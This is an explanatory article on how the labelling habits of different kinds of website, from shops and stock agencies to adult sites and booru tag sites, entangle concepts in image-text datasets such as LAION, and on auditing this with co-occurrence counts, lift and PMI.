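# How web captioning conventions entangle concepts in image-text training data

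## How a web caption becomes a training label

Image-text models connect pictures with language. Some score how well a sentence fits a photograph, and others, called text-to-image models, produce a picture from a written prompt. Both kinds learn from very large collections of images paired with text. Most of that text comes from the web, where people wrote it for shoppers, search engines or blind readers.

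Websites differ in how they label pictures. A stock-photo agency and a costume shop may both put the word "nurse" beside a photograph of a woman in white, though the two photographs can have little else in common. A labelling convention is a habit, shared by one kind of website, that determines what captions name, which words they use, and what they leave out. A model trained on captions from many kinds of website can learn to link concepts that its users would rather keep separate, such as youth and womanhood, or an ethnicity and pornography. Such a link is called an entanglement, and it means that asking the model for one concept, or changing it, also brings in or changes the other.

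### From a web page to a stored pair

Most captions in these collections begin as alt text, which web pages attach to images for search engines and for screen readers, which read pages aloud. Under WHATWG's *Living Standard*, the specification of HTML (the code of web pages), alt text should preserve the page's meaning when it replaces the image, but it need not describe the image. In one of the specification's examples, a story places the reader in a field west of a house. "The house is white, with a boarded front door" is correct alt text because it continues the story, while "A white house, with a boarded front door" is a mistake because it only describes the photograph. For a politician's portrait in a news article, the standard permits empty alt text because hair and skin colour are of no interest to the reader. A web author who follows the standard will therefore omit many of the visible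 facts that a learning program would need.

In practice, many images have no alt text, and much of what exists wasn't written to describe the picture. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the dataset LAION-5B, found that fewer than 40% of web images have any alt text and that site owners write much of it for search engines. One of its examples, "Garden center worker selling potted flower", describes the picture, but another, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", reads like a product listing. About 155 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion image-text pairs come from Pinterest and 140 million from the shop platform Shopify, so the habits of one company's users can have a large effect on the dataset.

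The garden-centre photograph might enter a dataset through Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web in roughly monthly snapshots of about three billion pages. Its files record the image tags on each page, including the picture's address and any alt text. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the German non-profit LAION built a dataset from those files. LAION's software collected the tags that had alt text, downloaded the pictures, removed duplicates, and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. LAION then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, to give each remaining pair a similarity score. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION discarded every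 pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold its members chose by looking at examples, and kept 413 million pairs.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the CLIP score cut-off for the larger LAION-5B to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. This step alone still removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. By Buschek and Thorp's count, raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have excluded another 937 million pairs. Filtering by this score also passes on any bias CLIP absorbed from its own training captions, which OpenAI has not published.

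The garden-centre page is now one row in a table. The row holds an identifier, the picture's address, alt text, height and width, the similarity score, and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content. It leaves out the heading, the price and the neighbouring paragraphs, from which a visitor could tell whether the page belonged to a shop or a newspaper. An auditor can still use the picture's address to sort pairs by the server that hosts the file, but that server may belong to Pinterest or a storage company rather than the page's author.

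LAION took LAION-5B offline after researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material through its links. The cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Many current models that match images to text or generate images still rely on alt-text collections, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

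### Learning from the pair

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained to match pictures with their texts, using 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768. One network turns each picture in a batch into a vector, and a second network does the same for each text. Comparing every picture with every text gives more than a billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both networks to raise the scores of real pairs and lower all the others. The garden-centre photograph's vector moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of the 32,767 others in the batch, including any that would have described the photograph equally well.

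The mathematics of this procedure has a known ideal. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a proof that the best possible score equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of picture and text. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if independent. For a picture *x* and a text *w*:

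$$\text{score}(x,w) = \log\frac{p(x,w)}{p(x)\,p(w)} + \text{constant} = \log\frac{p(x \mid w)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

A perfect CLIP would thus give a high score to a picture and a text if the picture appears beside that text more often than its overall frequency predicts. The text's accuracy affects the score only to the extent that people on the web tend to write accurate descriptions.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of text-to-image model, learns from the same pair by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the version on which Stable Diffusion rests. At each training step the program compresses a picture, adds random noise to it, and has a network predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. The training error is

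$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where ε is the noise the program added, ε_θ the network's prediction, *x_t* the noisy picture at noise level *t*, and *c* the caption in encoded form. If the words "potted flower" make certain shapes likelier, a network that uses them predicts the noise better, and training strengthens that use.

Generation reverses the process. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the program encodes the prompt, starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. The result is a sample from *p(x | c)*, the distribution of pictures that go with that text.

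Web captions shaped the early versions of Stable Diffusion in three ways. The developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, which pairs images with web captions. Those pairs had been selected using a CLIP model that was itself trained on web captions. CLIP's text encoder also turns the user's prompt into vectors, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) point out in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. Developers of newer generators often use detailed captions written by another model, according to *FineGRAIN* (2025). The training procedure still treats whatever text it receives as the label.

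### A word's meaning as a mixture

Neither procedure has an input for the source of a caption. CLIP receives a picture and a text, and the diffusion network receives a noisy picture, a noise level and a text. A model that fits its data well will therefore learn, for a word *w*, an average over all the sources *s* that use it:

$$p(x \mid w) = \sum_s p(s \mid w)\, p(x \mid w, s)$$

Here *p(x | w, s)* is the probability of picture *x* appearing beside the word *w* on one kind of website *s*, and *p(s | w)* is the share of captions with that word that come from that kind of site. This share is proportional to *p(s) p(w | s)*, so it depends on both the source's size and how often the source uses the word. A small group of sites that repeats a word in every listing can supply most of the captions with that word while adding little to the dataset as a whole.

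An invented example gives the arithmetic. Let 80% of the captions with the word "nurse" come from stock-photo sites, where 2% of the pictures show a costume, and 20% from costume shops, where 95% do. Then

$$0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.016 + 0.190 = 0.206$$

A model that reproduced its data exactly would draw a costume in 20.6% of its nurse pictures, which matches the rate in neither source. The shops supply a fifth of the captions but 92% of the costumes (0.190 out of 0.206). Halving their share of the captions to 10% would lower the rate to 11.3%, still more than five times the rate on the stock-photo sites.

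Real captions contain more than one word, and the other words indicate the source. "Nurse costume, size M" is very unlikely to come from a hospital. For a full caption *c*, the weights become *p(s | c)*, so a model can infer the likely source from the wording. The averaging is worst for short prompts, which provide little of this context.

Seshadri and colleagues found this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training images captioned with the word "president" included heads of associations and a basketball executive, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced national leaders, often American. When they searched the training data for captions worded like their prompt, they also found official portraits of American presidents. They then compared gender ratios across 62 occupations. The generated pictures initially appeared to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than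 the training pictures, but the gap fell to 4.35 points when the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and contained no gender words. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from using mismatched captions. The formula is a fair first approximation to what this model learned, provided one conditions on the whole wording of the prompt.

Developers can tell a model which kind of dataset each text came from. *Prefix Conditioning Unifies Language and Label Supervision* (2022) studies models trained on both web captions and ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into fixed classes. In such a mixture, "a photo of a dog" may come to mean a dog from ImageNet. The paper's method adds a token to the start of each text to mark which kind of dataset it came from. When the web-caption token was used at test time, average accuracy on eleven recognition tests rose from 49.5%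 to 57.8%.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did something similar for text-only models by putting each document's web domain in front of it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training with 33% less data. A model trained with such a label can learn *p(x | w, s)* and let the user choose *s*. Neither experiment separated shops from stock-photo agencies, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that labels would help in that case.

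### Three routes to entanglement

Captions can use one word in two senses, as in the nurse example or with ordinary homonyms such as "bat". Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 often drew both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, studied Stable Diffusion, a similar generator. They proposed that CLIP's text encoder represents an ambiguous word as a superposition, roughly a sum, of its meanings, and that the generator can draw both things when it receives a sum. The two senses of "nurse" might therefore produce either one costumed nurse in every five pictures or a trace of costume in most of them, which a simple count of costumes would miss.

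A word with only one meaning can still become entangled with another concept if the two often appear together in captions. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the 34,516 LAION-400M entries whose text matched "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture. In 34% of them, the text or web address also contained a term from a short list including "porn" and "sex". If one word seldom appears without the other, a model has little evidence about which part of the picture each describes. It needs examples of each word alone, and removing other dictionary senses would not provide them.

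Caption writers omit what they expect readers to assume. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, trace this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Writers apply this rule unevenly to people. In the LAION sample that Seshadri and colleagues studied, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

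For illustration, suppose women make up 20% of the mechanics pictured. Pictures whose captions don't mention gender then include 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.064 of the total showing women and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.560 showing men. Women are 10.3% of this group, about half their share of all the pictures. The pictures labeled only "mechanic" are therefore more heavily male than the full set, although every caption is true. These captions also don't help the model separate occupation from gender, because whatever a caption omits stays in the pixels but never reaches the generator as text, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*.

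Omission does not always do this. People rarely bother to write "yellow banana", yet Kamath and colleagues note that models handle such cases well. Colour words are common in other captions ("black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions), and a colour looks much the same from one object to the next, so a model can learn it from shoes and apply it to fruit. Omitting a word is more harmful when the word is rare in all captions, or when writers include it more often for one group than for another.

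### Correlations in the pictures themselves

Some associations would remain however the pictures were captioned. Photographs of boats, for example, mostly show water. A useful test is to imagine the same dataset with a complete and accurate caption for every picture, and ask how much of the association would remain.

In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, the gender imbalance for "engineer" comes from both the captions and the pictures. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures overall, in 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender, and in 10% of those whose captions did not. Prompts without a gender word also produced women 10% of the time. Better captions could raise that share to 25% at most, and would make it easier to request a female engineer explicitly. Reaching an even split would take different pictures, or different weights on the existing ones. Similarly, relabelling the costume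 shops' pictures as "nurse costume" weakens their link to "nurse" on its own, while deleting them changes what the model can draw.

Whether an association is unwanted depends on the use. Returning costumes for "nurse" is right for a costume shop's search engine but wrong for a hospital's brochure software. The measure of bias is also a choice. Seshadri and colleagues measured it as distance from a 50% share of women, but someone who took the actual workforce as the norm might reach a different conclusion about the same pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged suspected offensive material in LAION-5B but kept it in, and told users to decide for their own task. Whoever trains the model therefore has to decide, and can defend the decision more easily if they state how often they would accept an association before measuring how often it occurs.

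## Listing the labelling conventions of each kind of website

If a word's learned meaning is an average over the sites that use it, an auditor has to find out which sites those are and how each one labels its images. This is worth doing before counting anything, because the conventions determine which words to count. An auditor who doesn't know that fan-art sites label a drawing of a grown woman "1girl" won't think to search for that term.

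### Grouping and sampling by domain

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the text collection C4, began with the internet domains that supplied the text. The same first step works for captions. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 1,470,243 domains in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The median domain supplies 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about one caption. An auditor can therefore read samples from the largest domains one at a time and pool the rest.

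The largest sources in LAION-2B-en are Pinterest, Shopify, the slide-sharing site SlidePlayer, Amazon and eBay, but the mix changes from one subset to another. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) examines LAION-Aesthetics, which keeps only pictures that a model scored as attractive. Among the roughly 1.2 billion pictures with scores of at least 4.5, the top 25 domains supply about 36%, and most of them are shops, stock agencies or web hosts. Among the roughly 625,000 with scores of at least 6.5, the top 25 supply about 52%. Twelve of these domains are not in the top 25 for the larger group, and they are mainly sites such as DeviantArt and SmugMug, where artists and photographers show or sell their work. The inventory should therefore cover the subset that trained the model in question. LAION is still in use. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana et al., 2026)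 presents an open dataset for training image generators, and 46.3 million of its 103.8 million images come from LAION.

A large number of domains doesn't guarantee a variety of conventions. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, counted more than 100,000 domains in their dataset of 12 million pairs, and took this as a sign that no particular site or community had badly biased it. But ten thousand small shops, each with its own domain, can all write captions the same way. After listing the domains, the auditor should sort them into kinds, such as shops or newspapers, and draw a sample from each.

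Repeated captions get in the way of sampling. More than half of the captions in LAION-2B-en share their exact text with another caption, and "Front Cover" alone occurs about a million times. It helps to sample from the distinct texts and note beside each how often it occurs, since the model trains on every copy. If a habit shows up in a share *q* of a group's captions, a random sample of *n* captions will contain at least one example with probability

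$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An auditor who reads 59 captions has a 95% chance of seeing a captioning habit that affects 5% of captions. To have the same chance of seeing one that affects 1%, the auditor needs to read 299.

For each caption in the sample, the auditor records which attributes it mentions, the exact words used, which people they are applied to, and the likely reason. The reason is the hardest to establish because it seldom appears in the caption. It may be a site's rules for contributors or the software that fills in the alt text. Since LAION doesn't record page addresses, the auditor has to track down some of the original pages.

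### Shops, pin boards and slide decks

Buschek and Thorp explain that Shopify merchants often write alt text to rank higher in Google's results. Consistent with this, *What's In My Big Data?* lists "for sale" and "T-Shirt" among the most frequent phrases in LAION-2B-en. A shop has good reason to name the product and the brand, but little reason to mention the person wearing it. If mostly young women model a certain kind of sunglasses, the training data pairs the word for those sunglasses with images of young women.

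SlidePlayer accounts for 72 million pairs in LAION-5B. The site seems to fill in alt text automatically with the words on each slide. LAION's filter favours such pairs because CLIP tends to give its highest scores to pictures that contain the words of their caption. A biology term may therefore be paired with many pictures of the printed word, and a model could learn to draw the word when a user wants the organism it names.

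Pinterest is harder to classify. According to Buschek and Thorp, the site builds its visible captions from alt text, so users learned to write alt text before pinning a picture. Yet of the more than 22 million Pinterest posts collected for *MCM-DPO* (2025), a method for generating alt text, only about 150,000 (0.68%) yielded a usable sample with both post text and alt text. This is hard to reconcile with Pinterest being the largest source in LAION. One possible explanation is that most of Pinterest's alt text comes from the pin's title or from the page where the user found the picture. In that case, a caption on Pinterest's servers may follow the conventions of a shop or a magazine, and the auditor should classify it by its wording instead of its domain.

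### Stock agencies

Stock agencies' conventions are the easiest to document because the agencies publish their rules. Adobe Stock's *Artist Field Guide* (2021) tells contributors to give each picture a title and 15 to 35 keywords. Keywords for pictures of people should include gender, age and ethnicity, as supported by the model release (the form in which the person photographed consents to the picture's use). The guide divides adults into "young" (20–29), "mid" (30–39), "mature" (40–64) and "senior" (65 and over), and its examples use "girl" only for children and teenagers. It also rules out subjective words such as "cute" and "beautiful".

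123RF also asks contributors about the ethnicity, age and gender of the people in a picture, and 500px recommends taking all three from the model release. Agencies ask for these details because picture buyers search for them. Getty Images' *Understanding Inclusive Visual Storytelling* reports that searches for diversity and inclusion rose by 298% between 2019 and 2020.

These rules make stock agencies unusual in labelling white people as white. But the label may appear only in the keywords, and the title seems more likely to end up as alt text. In the examples from Adobe Stock, none of the titles includes anyone's ethnicity, though "Portrait of woman in parka" has the keyword "white". Shutterstock's diversity guidelines give four sample entries. One title includes the phrase "African American couple". Another mentions a girl's Down syndrome but not her ethnicity, although "caucasian" is among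 the keywords. Four entries can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that an auditor should record titles and keywords separately.

A keyword list also doesn't show what each word describes. Adobe Stock's entry for two women in an office includes "Asian", "Hispanic" and "muscular dystrophy" without showing which woman each term refers to. "White" is an ethnicity in the parka portrait and a colour in the entry for a sofa. In Shutterstock's entry for a transgender woman, "black" could refer to her or to her jacket. Agencies also add abstract themes such as "diversity", which Adobe Stock's examples attach to a wheelchair user and to groups of mixed ethnicity. A model trained on such lists could link disability and ethnicity through a word that describes neither.

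### News captions

News captions identify particular people and places. In a collection of New York Times pictures, 97% of captions contain at least one proper name, according to *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023). A typical caption in *COSMOS* (2021), a study of pictures used out of context, gives a man's full name and describes him leaning against his truck and watching smoke pass in Granby, but doesn't mention his age or appearance.

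Alt text on news sites can be even less descriptive. *Semantic Caching for Improving Web Affordability* (2025) collected images and alt text from 50 leading news sites. One BBC alt text begins with the name Erica Fischer, followed by an explanation that mobile homes burn easily in wildfires. The text doesn't indicate whether Fischer is in the picture, took it, or is the expert who made the statement. A model trained on enough captions like this can come to associate a person's name with the events that person talks about.

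One agency may follow both news and stock conventions. Shutterstock rejects documentary pictures for editorial use if the description lacks the correct year or place, and forbids brand names in descriptions of pictures for commercial use. Sorting by domain would group both kinds of picture together, so the auditor has to separate them by looking for dates and place names in the descriptions.

### Descriptions for blind readers

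Guidance on alt text for blind readers bases the description on what matters on the page, as in the WHATWG example of the politician's portrait. Under this test, a writer would mention a person's race, gender or disability only where the page is about it. Adobe Stock applies the test to sexual orientation and disability, which it asks for only if they are relevant to the content and the model has confirmed them, but it routinely asks for age, gender and ethnicity.

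The relevance test suits readers but gives a model a skewed sample. If writers mention a wheelchair only where disability is the subject, the word will appear with pictures of hospitals and awareness campaigns more often than with pictures of wheelchair users doing everyday things such as buying bread. Phrasing also varies. Shutterstock prefers "a person who has diabetes" to "a diabetic", so a search for either form alone will miss some captions.

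These rules probably govern only a small part of any scraped dataset. *MCM-DPO* cites an estimate that people have written alt text for about 2% of images on social media platforms such as Twitter. An auditor shouldn't assume that a caption follows accessibility guidance just because it came from an alt attribute.

### Adult sites

Adult sites sort their material into categories, and many category names refer to ethnicity, age or body type. Few published studies examine how these sites write alt text, so most of the evidence comes from the datasets. The clearest example is the overlap between "Desi" and sexual words that Birhane and colleagues found in LAION-400M.

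An adult site may repeat an ethnic term on every item in a category, but a family posting wedding photographs has no need to state its ethnicity. Age words raise a similar problem because adult sites also use words for youth to describe adult performers.

Datasets differ in how much pornographic material they contain. Changpinyo and colleagues excluded images that a pornography detector flagged, while LAION-5B kept such images. Because some links in the original release led to illegal material, an auditor of LAION should work from the text and web addresses without opening the images.

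### Fan-art tags and auto-taggers

Fan-art sites known as boorus use lists of tags instead of captions. The best known, Danbooru, holds more than 8 million user-tagged anime images, according to *Illustrious* (2024), a paper on an image generator for illustration. The tags cover the artist, character and series, as well as visible details such as hair length. *Danbooru2021*, a dataset copied from the site, lists "1girl" first among the most common descriptive tags.

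The Danbooru tag "1girl" works as a count. *AnimeAdapter* (2026), which sorts about 4,600 Danbooru tags by meaning, places it with "solo" among the tags for identity and number of characters. NovelAI, a company with an anime image generator, tells users to begin a prompt with "1boy", "1girl" or "1other". Of these, only "1girl" plausibly fits a picture of a grown woman, so the tag seems to cover female characters of every age. This is an inference from how people use the tag, and an auditor should check it against Danbooru's own definition. The Japanese art site pixiv, however, has a separate tag for women, which people generally apply to characters who look 20 or older, according to the pixiv Encyclopedia, a guide to the site's tags.

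*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) studies CivitAI, a site where people share image models, and finds that Danbooru's vocabulary has spread well beyond drawings. Most of what people share there are adapters, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new style, character or person. Training an adapter requires captioned pictures, and because writing captions takes time, many people use an auto-tagger. Several popular auto-taggers learned their labels from Danbooru, and common training tools include them.

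Suppose someone collects photographs of an actress to train an adapter for her. The tagger gives each photograph a list such as "1girl, red dress, white background", and training adjusts the adapter until those tags produce pictures like the photographs. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion separates digits from letters, so it processes "1girl" as "1" followed by "girl", the same token that occurs in ordinary captions about children. Training on the tag can therefore strengthen a link between "girl" and an adult woman, even if nobody involved chose the word.

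Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on CivitAI and could identify the tagging system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary, while 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its word list. Among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags, so these tags have become a common way to label photographs of people. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category, and roughly 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. The 70% figure may not hold for CivitAI as a whole, because many models contained no readable captions and the method could only recognise vocabulary with a distinctive pattern.

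Booru tag vocabulary can remain in captions even when they are written as prose. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes a captioning instruction for a language model to write continuous prose based on a picture's booru tags. The resulting captions may look like ordinary descriptions, so an auditor who searches only for comma-separated lists would miss them.

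### Conventions that dataset builders add

Dataset builders introduce some conventions after collecting the text from websites. Sharma et al. (2018) built one of the first large alt-text datasets, *Conceptual Captions*, with 3.3 million image-text pairs. According to *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019), Google's software replaced the names in each text with broader terms from the company's database of facts and deleted dates, numbers and many place names. An alt text about the musician Justin Timberlake at a 2017 festival in Franklin, Tennessee, became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city."

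Replacing names was meant to make captions easier to learn from, since a program can't be expected to name a stranger from a photograph. But it caused what *Informative Image Captioning with External Sources of Information* (2019) calls a "severe loss of information". Changpinyo and colleagues point out that Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart both became "actor". From their names, a model could have learned that these were two people and gained some evidence that one was a man and the other a woman. Without the names, it has to learn what an "actor" looks like from whoever appears in the pictures. Men made up 63.6% of the people annotators labelled in a sample from Conceptual Captions for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), though this figure isn't limited to actors.

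Replacement can also create new ambiguities, since "pop artist" could equally mean a painter like Andy Warhol. Ordinary quality checks don't catch this, because a caption can still fit its picture after losing the words that set one person apart from another. When the dataset's makers had people rate 4,000 of the captions, at least two of three raters judged 90.3% of them good.

For the larger Conceptual 12M, Changpinyo and colleagues kept most names but, to protect privacy, replaced people's names with a single marker meaning "person" in about a quarter of the texts. "Person" became much more frequent than in Conceptual Captions, and words like "actor" and "artist" became less frequent. The software also made mistakes. One of the paper's sample captions, a string of tags for a jellyfish wallpaper, has the person marker next to "Capricorn". Looser filters brought back many specific words.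 "Mehndi", the South Asian art of henna decoration, occurs 3 times in Conceptual Captions and 9,218 times in Conceptual 12M, which is only about four times as large.

Builders can also remove a whole source for unrelated reasons. Aubin and colleagues dropped 2.42 million images from domains including Shutterstock and Getty to reduce material from providers with restrictive terms. The inventory should include choices like these alongside the websites, with the builder's documentation as evidence. A first inventory for a dataset like LAION might look like the table below, where the last column lists risks to test for.

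| Source | Labelling convention | Concepts it risks merging |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | Name the product and brand, seldom the wearer | A garment and the wearer's age or sex; an occupation and its costume |
| Slide-sharing sites | Copy the words on the slide | A thing and its name in print |
| Stock agencies | List age, gender, ethnicity and abstract themes | Disability and ethnicity, through "diversity"; colours and race |
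| News sites | Name people, places and dates | A person and the events they comment on |
| Descriptions for blind readers | Mention what matters to the page | Disability and medical or campaign settings |
| Adult sites | Repeat category words for ethnicity and age | Ethnicity and pornography; youth and womanhood |
| Booru tag sites and auto-taggers | Count female characters with "1girl" | Girls and adult women |
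| Dataset builders | Replace names with words such as "actor" | An occupation and the gender most often pictured |

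## Counting which words appear together in captions

An inventory of labelling conventions gives an auditor suspicions to check, for instance that captions have tied an ethnic term to pornography, or wheelchairs to hospitals. The easiest way to check one is to count words in the captions without opening the images. The auditor picks a term, finds every caption that contains it, and counts how often another word, or any word from a list, appears in those captions.

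Counting is also quick. *What's In My Big Data?* searched all of C4 for a list of offensive words and identity terms in about three and a quarter hours, at an estimated computing cost of $31. Captions are much shorter than C4 documents, with a median of 10 tokens in LAION-2B-en compared with 227 in C4.

### Lift and PMI

A raw count means little, because common words turn up beside everything. Auditors therefore compare the rate beside the term with the base rate, the rate in the whole dataset. Lift is the ratio of the two. For words *a* and *b*,

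$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)} = \frac{N \, n_{ab}}{n_a \, n_b}$$

where *N* is the number of captions, *n_a* and *n_b* are the numbers that contain each word, and *n_ab* is the number that contain both. PMI is the logarithm of lift. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) gives the same formula in raw counts and adds up a word's inflected forms, so that "wheelchair" and "wheelchairs" would count as one word.

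In an invented dataset of 100 million captions, "wheelchair" occurs in 20,000, "hospital" in 500,000, and both together in 1,500. If the words were independent, 0.5% of the wheelchair captions, or 100, would contain "hospital". The lift is 1,500 / 100 = 15, and the PMI is log₂ 15, or about 3.9. Independent words have a lift of 1 and a PMI of 0.

Lift is the same in both directions, but the two conditional rates are not. Here 7.5% of wheelchair captions mention a hospital, and only 0.3% of hospital captions mention a wheelchair. A model trained on these captions might well put wheelchair users in hospitals, but it would be unlikely to put wheelchairs in every hospital. Lift also cannot exceed 1/*p(b)*, so a word that occurs in a fifth of all captions can score at most 5. An auditor should report both rates beside the lift.

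Rare words cause the opposite problem. Two words that each occur in ten of the 100 million captions, and appear together in one, have a lift of a million. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) counted pairs of object names in a few billion web documents and found that even bizarre pairs recurred many times, so it discarded any pair that appeared together fewer than a million times.

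An auditor who doesn't suspect any particular pair of words can compute PMI for every pair. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did this for the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions, after dropping words such as "the". PMI predicted the recognition accuracy of a CLIP model trained on those captions, which was 14 percentage points lower on pictures of the least associated pairs than on pictures of the most associated ones. Their printed formula divides the counts by the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of captions. This shifts every PMI value by the same amount, so the pairs keep their ranking but zero no longer marks independence.

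For captions made of tags, Wagner and Cetinic drew a network in which thicker lines join tags that occur together more often. Such a network can help researchers choose which pairs to test.

### Sexual terms beside "Desi", "Latina" and "Nun"

Birhane and colleagues began their count after LAION-400M's search page returned pornography for ordinary queries such as "Aunty" and "Nigerian". The search software, which relied on CLIP, might have been at fault, so they turned to the captions. They downloaded the dataset's 32 files of captions and image addresses and selected every entry whose caption contained a chosen search term. They searched these captions and addresses for seven strings: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a swear word. They also looked up the safety label that LAION had given each picture using CLIP.

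| Search term | Matching captions | Also with a listed string | Labelled "NSFW" (not safe for work) | Labelled "unsure" | Labelled "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |

LAION had described its label as more likely to flag too much than too little. Yet it marked only 1.4% of the "Desi" hits as unsafe, and Birhane and colleagues concluded that it was unreliable. Part of the disagreement may instead arise because the label is based on the picture, while the list is matched against the text. The same audit found many harmless pictures with sexual or offensive tags in their captions.

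### What the word list may have caught

Some of the seven strings have innocent uses, as in "hot chocolate" or "adult sizes". The paper also doesn't mention requiring whole-word matches. Without that requirement, "hot" matches "photo" and "hotel", "sex" matches "Essex" and "unisex", and "rape" matches "grape". Image addresses often include a folder called "photos", so a wedding photographer's picture of a Desi bride could count as a sexual hit.

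The search terms themselves probably did not have this problem. "Desi" is the beginning of "design", and far more than 34,516 of the collection's 414 million captions must contain "design". Birhane and colleagues therefore seem to have matched "Desi" as a whole word, and they may have matched the seven strings the same way.

Accidental matches are unlikely to explain all the hits. If they were equally common for all three search terms, they could make up at most 16.4% of the captions for any term, because that is the total rate for "Nun". Even at that maximum, about half of the "Desi" hits would need another explanation. The assumption of equal rates is rough, because nuns and Desi brides appear on different kinds of website.

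A more serious gap is that Birhane and colleagues didn't report how often the seven strings occur in LAION-400M as a whole, so nobody can compute a lift from their table. The lift for "Desi" would be 34 if 1% of all entries match, but only 2.3 if 15% do, which is conceivable if every "photo" counts as a match. LAION's own estimate that under 1% of the dataset is unsafe can't serve as the base rate, because it comes from the picture label. That label flags 164 of the "Desi" entries, or 0.5%, which is not clearly above average. An association of unknown size almost certainly exists, since searches for similar terms returned pictures that plainly came from pornographic sites.

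Search patterns that work on web pages can fail badly on captions. *What's In My Big Data?* searched LAION-2B-en for phone numbers and found 14.7 million matches. In a sample checked by hand, only 7% were phone numbers, compared with 92% for the same pattern on C4, a corpus of web page text. One false match in the captions was a property listing's reference number.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) points out that word lists also miss harmful pages that contain no listed word, and wrongly flag academic discussion and text about minorities. Some lists were originally made for other purposes. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the one used to filter C4 was first used to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words.

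### What a sound count would report

The auditor publishes the exact search patterns, including the rule for matching whole words, so that readers can repeat the count. The auditor also reports counts for captions and image addresses separately, because an address that contains "porn" is good evidence of where a picture came from, but the model receives text only from the caption.

The same patterns then need a base rate. Captions that mention people provide a fairer one than the whole dataset, which has so many captions about objects such as sofas and T-shirts that almost any term for people would look unusual. Comparing "Desi" with other ethnic or regional terms, such as "Punjabi" or "Italian", would show whether the association is peculiar to it.

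Next, someone has to read a random sample of the hits, both beside the term and in the comparison captions. If a share *r_a* of the term's captions match the list, and a fraction *π_a* of those matches are truly sexual, while *r* and *π* are the same quantities for the comparison captions, then

$$\text{corrected lift} = \frac{r_a \, \pi_a}{r \, \pi}$$

Suppose that 10% of all captions match the list, and that 20% of those matches are sexual, compared with 90% of the "Desi" matches. The raw lift is 34.1 / 10 = 3.4, but the corrected lift is (0.341 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.2), or about 15. False matches can therefore hide an association as well as create one. A small sample is enough to estimate the share of matches that are correct. If 90 of 100 sampled matches are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 83% to 94%. The correction still misses sexual captions that contain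 none of the listed words.

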